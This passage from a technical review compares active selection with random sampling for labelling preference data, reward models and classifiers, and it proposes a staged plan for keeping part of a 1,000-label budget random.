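| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Fixed pair: Qwen 3 with 32 billion and 0.6 billion parameters | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Selecting by uncertainty alone produced a worse chat model than random sampling did, and its advantage for the reward model was within the noise. The two rules that select for a large gap clearly beat random sampling for both models. With 5,000 to 10,000 labels chosen by these rules, the chat model outperformed one trained on 60,000 random labels. Reward models needed 40,000 selected labels to match 60,000 without active selection, a smaller reduction of about a third.

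The researchers trained both final models separately from the reward heads, so these labels also helped models that hadn't selected them. The gains for chat models held on three other prompt collections. Random sampling did much better with two alternatives to DPO than with DPO itself, but only after many labels.

According to Melikidze and colleagues, Dwaracherla and colleagues adapted double Thompson sampling to train reward models in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024), which is also the source of the idea of a penalty that keeps the reward heads apart. In Melikidze and colleagues' trial, the rule did worse than random sampling. They attribute this to the rule being good at finding strong responses, so that it often compares two of them and teaches the model little about what makes a response bad. Their trial tested the rule as a way to build a dataset and did not repeat the earlier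 work.

The rule in the last row of the table always pairs a large model's response with a small model's and assumes that the large model's is better, so it needs no labels or uncertainty estimates. For the chat model, it did at least as well as every active rule, including the two winning rules. A random draw from 30 models is therefore a weak baseline for DPO, because a team usually knows which of its models are strong. A better baseline would pair a random strong model with a random weak one. This might also avoid the fixed pair's poor result on reward modelling, which Melikidze and colleagues attribute to its reliance on only two models.

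Active selection needs fewer labels here but more computation. It generates 30 responses to each of 60,000 prompts, or 1.8 million in total, while random sampling needs only two per prompt. The saving in labels is worthwhile if people label the pairs, but less clearly so if a language model does.

### Confidence intervals on fixed features

Theory also gives a reason to expect gains from active selection. In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) assume that a response's reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, such as those of a pretrained language model. Their method selects for labeling the prompt and pair of responses whose estimated reward gap has the widest confidence interval. They also prove that drawing prompts at random can fail badly.

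Their example has many prompts with two responses each, and the first response is always better by the same margin. On all but one prompt, the first response is 1 higher in feature 1 and otherwise the same as the second. On the odd prompt, it is 0.5 lower in feature 1 and 0.87 higher in feature 2. If the random sample misses the odd prompt, the model learns only that feature 1 is good and confidently picks the wrong response there. With 10,000 prompts and 100 random labels, the proof gives at least a 98% chance of this outcome.

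Das and colleagues' method would reach the odd prompt within two labels. Once the model has one label about feature 1, the only prompt that tests feature 2 has the widest interval, so the method chooses it. This works because the features already distinguish the odd prompt. If a pretrained model gave it the same features as the others, the method would be no more likely to choose it than any other prompt.

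The proof measures performance by the worst prompt. The randomly trained model in the example is right about 9,999 prompts out of 10,000, so its failure would barely change its average accuracy. As with the Waterbirds photographs, the benefit of selection depends on how much weight a team gives to rare cases. In experiments with GPT-2 on film reviews, Das and colleagues report that selection significantly improved both the reward model and the final language model compared with random prompts. They report a similar improvement in the final model for gemma-2b on Anthropic's comparisons.

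Zhao and Jun argue that the widest interval is the wrong target if the goal is to know which response is better in each pair. Suppose 100 pairs each test a different feature, and the reward gap is 1 in 99 of them and 0.1 in the other. The number of labels needed to settle a pair grows with 1/gap², so if a clear pair needs one unit of labelling, the close pair needs about 100. A rule that keeps all the intervals equally narrow gives every pair about as many labels as the close one, or about 10,000 units in total. Random sampling also spreads its labels evenly, so it needs about as many. Zhao and Jun's rule, interval width minus predicted gap, needs only about 200 units because it stops labelling a pair once its interval excludes zero.

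They tested the rule on human comparisons from Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset. They trained only a linear layer, on features from a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion parameters, using labels in batches of 50. Over 50 random splits of the data into training and test sets, the layer consistently predicted new comparisons more accurately when trained with their rule than with random sampling, uncertainty sampling or the rule of Das and colleagues. Random sampling was a fair baseline because it drew from the same pool and trained the same linear layer. However, the splits reuse the same labels, so they show less variation than 50 new rounds of labelling would.

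Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models judged the picks. The paper reports relative gains, so if a random response scores 2, the baseline's pick 4 and their rule's pick 4.2, the gain is 0.2 / 2, or 10%. The results favoured their rule over all five baselines, but some of the confidence intervals included zero.

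### Checking the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Labels for these models take a lot of work because someone has to find the first mistake. In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) had a mathematics model write solutions to 100,000 problems and a stronger reasoning model, QwQ-32B, label the solutions.

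The reward model had several heads on a shared backbone, and training updated both. The model went through the solutions in batches and sent one to the labeller only if, at some step up to the first predicted mistake, the average prediction was less than 95% confident or the heads' predictions had a standard deviation above 0.005. With half the labels, it reached an F1 score of 0.673 on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, and matched the model trained on every label. Duan and colleagues report a lead of 3.3% over random selection at that budget. Using both criteria worked better than using either alone.

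This is uncertainty-based selection in the ordinary sense. The labels suit it because a step in a calculation is either correct or incorrect, so they should have much less of the noise that limits savings on preference comparisons.

But the random baseline is weak. Duan and colleagues used the scores of the full-data model partway through its training, on the grounds that the data were in random order, instead of training a separate model on a random half of the data. At the same number of labels, the active model was further through its pass over the data, because it had skipped some. If the training steps became smaller towards the end, as is common, that could account for part of the active model's lead. They also tried 12 combinations of thresholds on the benchmark they report, though most of these beat the random curve.

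Counting labels may also overstate the saving. If each step has a 10% chance of looking uncertain, the rule keeps 19% of two-step solutions but 65% of ten-step ones. Longer solutions take more work to check, so half the labels could take well over half the work.

Duan and colleagues then used the trained model to pick solutions from more than a million unlabelled ones and trained on those as well. The resulting model beat an earlier process reward model by 0.7 points with about a fifth of its estimated labelling cost. The earlier project also used a different labelling procedure, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of selection.

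### Rules that choose different pairs

Four of the rules that beat random sampling in these trials combine the same two quantities in different ways. One is the predicted gap between the responses, and the other is the model's uncertainty about that gap. The example below leaves out the details of how each method estimates them:

| Pair | Predicted gap | Uncertainty | Gap + uncertainty | Uncertainty − gap |
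|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| C | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Muldrew and colleagues' rule uses only the gap and picks pair A. DeltaUCB adds uncertainty to the gap and picks pair B. Das and colleagues' rule uses only uncertainty and picks pair C. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the gap from the uncertainty and picks pair D.

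These results can all be right because the trials had different goals. Zhao and Jun wanted a reward model that ranks existing pairs correctly, and such a model would learn little from a pair whose order is already clear. DPO trains the language model to write better responses, and a clear contrast between a good and a bad response may help more with that. This explanation fits less well with Melikidze and colleagues' trial, where pairs with large gaps produced better reward models.

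Part of the explanation may be how much the responses differ. The earlier figure of 2.8 labels at p = 0.9 for each label at p = 0.5 assumes that the features of the two responses differ by the same amount in both pairs. Information grows with the square of that difference, so a label on the p = 0.9 pair gives more information once its responses differ by more than about 1.7 times as much as those in the other pair. Responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and a 32-billion-parameter one could easily differ that much more, while two samples from the same chatbot may not.

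The widest-range rule measures uncertainty for each response alone, which is the flaw described earlier, so its poor result does not show that uncertainty about the gap is useless. Melikidze and colleagues did not test a rule that measures uncertainty about the gap itself, as the rule of Das and colleagues does.

### The trials side by side

The table compares these trials with Gleave and Irving's and with BAL-PM, Melo and colleagues' method. It does not include every trial in this field. A dash means the number of runs is not given here.

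| Trial | What the method selects | Model that scores the items | Who labels | What random means | Runs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Pairs that are close or cause disagreement | Fully fine-tuned ensemble | People, earlier | Random pairs from the pool | 5 | No significant gain |
| Melo and colleagues | Pairs by BALD and prompt coverage | Heads on a frozen model | People, earlier | Random pairs, with repeated posts | 5 | 33% fewer labels |
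| Muldrew and colleagues | Pairs with the largest gap | The chat model itself | GPT-4 | Random prompts, two new responses | 9 | Up to 6 points higher win rate |
| Das and colleagues | Prompts and pairs with the widest interval | Linear reward on fixed features | – | Random prompts | – | Reported improvement |
| Duan and colleagues | Solutions with an uncertain step | Heads on a backbone that also trains | QwQ-32B | Full-data model partway through training | – | Half the labels |
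| Zhao and Jun | Pairs by interval width minus gap | Linear layer on a frozen model | People, earlier | Random pairs from the pool | 50 splits | Higher accuracy |
| *Random Is Hard to Beat* | Uncertain prompts, then pairs with the largest gap | The chat model itself | Reward models or GPT-5 | Random pairs of the same new responses | 3 | Random ahead in 17 of 27 settings |
| Melikidze and colleagues, DeltaUCB | Pairs by gap plus uncertainty | Heads on a frozen model | A language model | Random pair from 30 responses | – | A sixth of the labels for DPO, two-thirds for reward models |
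| Melikidze and colleagues, widest range | Most uncertain pairs | Heads on a frozen model | A language model | Random pair from 30 responses | – | Worse for DPO, no clear difference for reward models |

### What could explain the pattern

Whether a study froze the language model's features does not fully explain whether active selection beat random sampling. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned every layer of their ensemble and found no gain, while Melo and colleagues and Zhao and Jun kept the language model fixed and found one. But Muldrew and colleagues and Duan and colleagues trained the whole network and also report gains. Even with frozen features, BALD alone failed for Melo and colleagues, and the widest-range rule failed for Melikidze and colleagues. None of the trials compares frozen features with full fine-tuning while keeping the selection rule and the data the same.

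Whether the responses are newly generated doesn't explain the pattern either. *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) distinguishes the real use of active learning, on responses the model has just written, from tests on existing datasets. Gleave and Irving suspected that active selection would help more with new responses. But it brought no consistent gain on the new responses in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, while Melo and colleagues and Zhao and Jun found gains on existing datasets.

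The variety of the candidates may matter more than whether they are new. Oh and colleagues suggest that selection adds little after strong pretraining because random responses from a capable model are already informative. Melikidze and colleagues also started from a capable model, but gained a lot by choosing among responses from 30 models of very different quality. When one model writes all the candidates, even the largest difference in quality between them may be small. A direct test would use the same selection rule on candidates from one model and candidates from many, then train the same chat model on each selected set.

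Cleaner labels could also help. Muldrew and colleagues asked GPT-4 to compare 50 pairs twice, and it gave the same answer more than 90% of the time. People gave the same answer 68% of the time in the earlier study of repeated comparisons. By the earlier calculation, uncertainty sampling could reduce labelling by at most a factor of about 1.8 when labellers agree 72% of the time, and about 5 when they agree 90% of the time. Savings found with a language model as labeller may therefore be smaller with human labellers. But clean labels aren't enough, since active selection lost to random sampling in all six settings with GPT-5 judges.

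The trials with human labels reused existing comparisons instead of having people label the pairs each method selected, so they can't show whether those pairs are slower or harder for people to judge. The trials with language models as judges have another weakness. Muldrew and colleagues used GPT-4 both to label the training pairs and to measure the result, so part of the gain could come from fitting GPT-4's preferences more closely.

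The pattern that best fits these results is that every clear gain in the table came from researchers testing their own method. Gleave and Irving tested existing ideas, as did Oh and colleagues, and neither group found a clear gain. In Melikidze and colleagues' trial, their two new selection rules beat random sampling, while all three existing rules did worse than random on the chat model.

The gains may still be real. Researchers usually publish a new method because it worked, and they know how to set it up well. But they have more reason to tune it than to strengthen random sampling, and a team that adopts the method won't have their experience with it. Hostility to active learning is unlikely to explain the negative result in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, because one of its researchers, Wonho Bae, also helped design Uncertainty Herding, an active learning method.

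## How much of the review budget should stay random?

A team can split its review budget between random sampling and uncertainty-based selection. For a budget of 1,000 reviews, a sensible plan is to draw a little under half at random, most of them early. That figure comes mainly from calculation. The experiments that come closest to testing it used simple classifiers and image collections, and none shows what share would be best for a chatbot company.

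### What random labels buy

Random sampling can find groups of faulty answers that the uncertainty scores miss, like the answers quoting an old price in the earlier example. If a fault affects 1% of answers, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected answer. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is 26%.

Random labels also give an unbiased estimate of how often the classifier is wrong. The company saves the classifier's prediction for each random answer before review, then compares it with the reviewer's verdict. If the classifier gets 15 of 300 wrong, its error rate is about 5%, give or take 2.5 points. The company can train on those 300 verdicts afterwards, so the estimate needs no extra labels.

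The random labels also serve as a control group. The company can train one classifier on all its labels and another on only the random ones, then test both on random answers held out in turn. If exactly one of the two classifiers is right on 10% of answers, 300 test answers are enough to reliably detect a difference in accuracy of about 5 points. By the earlier power calculation, 300 is far too few to detect a gain of a point or two. But if 700 more random labels would have helped a lot, 300 test answers are enough to notice that the 700 selected labels added almost nothing.

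### The mixture rule and its weights

For each label, a program draws uniformly from the pool with probability ρ and otherwise follows the score. Suppose the pool holds N answers and the score rule picks answer x with probability s(x). The overall chance of picking x is then

P(x) = ρ/N + (1 − ρ) s(x).

Random sampling would pick x with probability 1/N. Dividing that by P(x) gives the weight that corrects for the selection:

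w(x) = 1 / (ρ + (1 − ρ) N s(x)).

N s(x) is the number of times likelier the score rule is to pick x than random sampling. It can't be negative, so no weight can exceed 1/ρ. With ρ = 0.3, the limit is 3.3:

| Score rule's chance of picking the answer, relative to random sampling | Weight with ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| Never picks it | 3.33 |
| Same chance | 1.00 |
| 10 times the chance | 0.14 |
| 100 times the chance | 0.01 |

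The weights cancel the effect of selection because P(x) w(x) is always 1/N, so the average weighted error equals the error over the whole pool. This depends on the random share. If a score rule without one never selects 1% of the pool, and the classifier gets all of those answers wrong, the estimated error is one percentage point too low.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, point out that this kind of mixture makes any selection method correctable. They also show that the simple weight is slightly wrong when people label each item only once, because the pool shrinks as labelling goes on. For the m-th of M labels, their corrected weight is

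v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [1 / ((N − m + 1) P) − 1],

where P is the chance of picking that item from those still unlabelled. The fraction in front is never above 1, so the limit of 1/ρ still holds.

If a team simply takes the top-scored answers, fully correcting with these weights would amount to ignoring the 700 selected labels and using the 300 random ones. In a pool of 100,000, the top-scored answer has a 70% chance of being picked next, so its weight is at most about 0.01, while each random answer has a weight of about 3.3. Drawing by score, as described for batches, avoids this by spreading the probability over many answers.

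### The worst case for 1,000 labels

Suppose ρ = 0.3 and the classifier learns nothing from the 700 uncertain answers, perhaps because nobody can judge them from the text. The classifier is then as good as one trained on 300 random labels. If its error above the noise floor is inversely proportional to the number of useful labels, and it would have been 3 points above the floor with 1,000 random labels, it is now 10 points above.

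A larger random share limits this loss but also limits the gain. The table uses a saving factor of 1.8, the rough upper limit calculated earlier for preference comparisons with 72% agreement:

| Random share ρ | Largest weight | Equivalent random labels if selected ones teach nothing | Equivalent random labels if each selected one is worth 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 1,720 |
| 30% | 3.3 | 300 | 1,560 |
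| 50% | 2 | 500 | 1,400 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 700 | 1,240 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Selected labels can also hurt performance. In Lowell and colleagues' experiments on customer reviews, one network did worse when trained on 20% of the pool chosen by a committee than on a random 10%. To protect against this, the company can train a second classifier on the random labels alone and fall back on it if needed.

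### Labelling by coin flip

*Importance Weighted Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, 2008) bases its method on such weights. Answers arrive one at a time. For each, the program sets a probability p, requests a label with that probability, and gives the answer a weight of 1/p if it is labelled.

The method sets p by how much the remaining classifiers disagree about the answer, and drops a classifier only when its weighted error is clearly higher than the best one's. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this eventually finds the best available classifier, even when none fits the data perfectly. Dasgupta's threshold learner, which got stuck at 5% error, had no such guarantee.

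They also prove that if p never falls below a floor, the method needs at most 2/floor² times as many labels as ordinary supervised learning. That is 200 times for a floor of 0.1 and about 22 times for a floor of 0.3, so the guarantee rules out permanent failure but is of little use to a team with 1,000 labels. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Sequential Decision Making* (2026), which analyzes this scheme, notes that the correction is also exact only on average.

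In a practical version, ten decision trees trained on the first tenth of the data supplied the disagreement, with a floor of 0.1. The comparison classifier trained on every label:

| Dataset | Share of labels used | Error with weighted selection | Error with all labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 40% | 14.1% | 14.5% |
| spambase | 44% | 9.0% | 8.9% |
| pima | 68% | 23.3% | 26.4% |
| letter | 75% | 13.8% | 13.0% |
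| yeast | 82% | 28.8% | 28.6% |

Beygelzimer and colleagues present this as a substantial saving with no loss of accuracy, but the table doesn't include a classifier trained on a random sample of the same size. A random 40% of the adult dataset might have done nearly as well, so these results don't show that selection beat random sampling.

### Why the correction can hurt neural networks

Most work on neural networks ignores the bias. Farquhar and colleagues found that only two of 15 highly cited papers on active learning with images mentioned it. Their experiments suggest that ignoring it during training does little harm and can even help.

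The first experiment fitted a straight line to curved data, using a selection rule that favoured unusual points. Without weights to correct for this selection, those points pulled the line away from the best fit to the whole pool. With the weights, a few labels were enough to almost reach that fit. The second experiment trained a network with about 80,000 parameters on handwritten digits, with some digits rarer than others and some labels wrong. The weights removed the bias from the error estimate, as intended, but the network trained with them was slightly less accurate. The weights gave similar or slightly worse results on clothing images, on a balanced set of digits and with a different kind of network.

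They attribute this to two biases that partly cancel. Selection favours difficult items, which makes the error on the labelled set look too high. A flexible network fits its own training labels better than new ones, which makes that error look too low. For the straight line, the second bias was tiny, so removing the first helped. For the digits, the two biases were similar in size, so removing the first left the second uncorrected. In Van Tulder and Loog's tests, dropping the weights often improved results, which is consistent with this explanation.

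So the choice depends on the classifier. Weights are most likely to help a simple model that can't fit all its labels, such as a classifier with 20 features trained on 1,000 verdicts. A linear layer on 4,096 features can fit 1,000 verdicts exactly, so it probably behaves more like the network.

Farquhar and colleagues recommend the weights more firmly for measuring error. Suppose a classifier is wrong on 5% of answers overall, but on 30% of the least certain tenth of the pool. If the score rule draws evenly from that tenth, the error estimate from all 1,000 weighted labels has a standard error of 0.8 points, compared with 1.3 for the 300 random labels alone and 0.7 for 1,000 random labels. Here too, the classifier must make its predictions before it trains on the labels.

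### Experiments with more or less randomness

In one setting, theory supports making the random share as large as possible. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2022), in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions*, study logistic regression with far more features than labels. They prove that choosing items near the decision boundary does worse than random sampling when the random share is small, even with error-free labels and the true boundary known. They found the same failure on real data from areas such as finance and chemistry, where a larger random starting set narrowed the gap with random sampling.

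The reason is that items near the boundary carry little signal. Suppose only one of 1,000 features determines the label, and its average size is 2 among random items but 0.2 among items near the boundary. In a simplified form of their result, the classifier's weight on the useless features, relative to the useful one, is about

√(999 / number of labels) / average size of the useful feature.

The ratio is 1.6 with 100 random labels and 16 with 100 labels near the boundary. With 30 random labels and 70 near the boundary, the average size is 0.74 and the ratio is 4.3. Selection therefore hurts here, and making 30% of the labels random removes most of the harm. A linear reward layer with thousands of features and a few hundred comparisons also has more features than labels, although pretrained features are far from random noise.

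Hacohen and Weinshall reach a different recommendation for larger budgets. In their earlier example, half the items are easy and half are hard. The best labelled set above 63 labels is a mixture of random items and extra hard ones, and the random part shrinks as the budget grows:

| Total labels | Random labels in the best mixture | Random share |
|---|---|---|
| 63 | 63 | 100% |
| 100 | 67 | 67% |
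| 200 | 76 | 38% |
| 1,000 | 152 | 15% |

A team can nearly match the best mixture by labelling 63 random items first and only hard items after that. At 200 labels, this gives an error of 0.237, compared with 0.234 for the best mixture and 0.30 for random sampling. Hacohen and Weinshall also tested mixtures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training 20 networks for each. Pure methods worked best at very small and very large budgets, with only a short range in between. Their method SelectAL used random sampling for only one round in ten.

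This is evidence against a permanent random share if only accuracy on benchmark images matters. The theory assumes that the team can recognise hard items, which rules out groups that the scores miss. It also assigns no value to an error estimate or a control group.

Hacohen and colleagues found that TypiClust beat the other methods even after a random first batch, and did better still when it chose the first batch itself. But a first batch chosen by TypiClust can't provide an unbiased error estimate, and the text experiments described earlier suggest that the gain from using one would be small when there are only two possible verdicts.

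In Uncertainty Herding, the gradual shift towards uncertainty comes from the scoring rule. The method from Bae and colleagues adds the item that most increases

average over the pool of (uncertainty of each item × its similarity to the nearest labelled item).

With few labels, the method rescales the classifier's probabilities until its uncertainty is nearly the same everywhere, so similarity decides the choice. As labels accumulate, the uncertainty scores spread out. The method also counts an item as covered only by closer and closer neighbours, until uncertainty decides. The table shows average leads over random sampling, in points of accuracy, at small, medium and large budgets:

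| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | −0.4, −0.1, +2.5 | −0.3, −0.4, +1.1 |
| Similarity only | +5.0, +6.2, +0.1 | +4.1, +2.8, −2.2 |
| Uncertainty Herding | +5.5, +7.8, +3.0 | +5.5, +4.3, +2.1 |

The gradual shift matters, because a version with fixed settings did worse than similarity alone at small and medium budgets and worse than margin at large ones. Machnio and colleagues got a poor result with Uncertainty Herding on CIFAR-10, which is a reason for caution. The method also picks no outputs at random, so its labels can't give an unbiased estimate of error.

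Other methods add randomness without giving every item a chance of selection. The method in *Active, Continual Fine Tuning of Convolutional Neural Networks for Reducing Annotation Efforts* (2018) draws at random from a shortlist of the highest-scored items, partly because early mistakes can lock a learner into a poor hypothesis. If the shortlist holds 500 of 100,000 answers, the other 99,500 cannot be selected in that round, and weighting the reviewed answers cannot correct for their absence.

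A team could also adjust the random share based on results. *Exponentiated Gradient Exploration for Active Learning* (2014) tries several shares and favours those that lead to clicks from users. A review team doesn't get feedback that quickly. With 30 random answers per round and a classifier that is right 80% of the time, the measured accuracy has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the share would mostly change in response to noise.

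### The right share for reward models

The preference trials described earlier compare whole selection methods, so they don't show what share of the budget should stay random. *Random Is Hard to Beat*, for example, compares entirely random selection with entirely active selection and leaves hybrid methods and schedules for future work.

A calculation can still narrow the range. Suppose each selected comparison is worth either 1.8 random ones or nothing, and error above the noise floor is inversely proportional to the number of useful labels. The share with the lowest expected error depends on the chance that selection fails completely:

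| Chance that selected labels teach nothing | Best random share |
|---|---|
| 2% | 25% |
| 5% | 38% |
| 10% | 52% |
| 30% | 83% |

Even a small risk of complete failure justifies a large random share, because a classifier trained on very few useful labels performs poorly. Most of the failures measured in text classification were mild, which suggests that complete failure is uncommon, but groups of answers that nobody can judge could still cause it. The table's figures are for a team that never notices the failure. If the team checks early and can return to random sampling, it can use a smaller random share later.

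### A staged procedure

The plan below applies this to 1,000 labels. Its numbers are judgements based on the calculations above, and a team should adjust them to its own budget.

| Stage | Random | Chosen by score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 0 |
| Trial, two rounds of 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Main phase, six rounds of 100 | 150 | 450 |
| Total | 450 | 550 |

1. **Start at random.** Draw 200 answers from the whole pool, or 200 comparisons with no prompt repeated. If the team already knows of a rare fault, it can search for examples and label them too, but it should leave them out of error estimates.
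2. **Run a trial.** In each round, draw the 50 random items first, so that selection can't remove anything from that draw. Then draw 50 by score, with a limit of one comparison per prompt. Save each item's selection probability and the current model's prediction before anyone labels it.
3. **Compare the two halves.** Use the two checks described earlier, counting the "cannot judge" marks and having a second person label a sample from each half. If the selected half has far more of those marks, the team should remove that group of items or change the score, and label at random until it has done so.
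4. **Lower the random share.** If the trial looks sound, use 25 random items and 75 selected ones per round. Halfway through, train with and without the selected labels and compare the results on held-out random items.
5. **Finish with two models.** Train one on all the labels and one on the random labels alone. Keep the first unless the second is clearly better. Use weights in training only if the model is too simple to fit its labels, and report the error measured on random items.

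If the trial exposes a complete failure, the team has wasted 100 labels and can still collect 900 random ones. If it misses the failure, the model is as good as one trained on 450 random labels. If each selected label is worth 1.8 random ones, the 1,000 labels are equivalent to 1,440 random ones.
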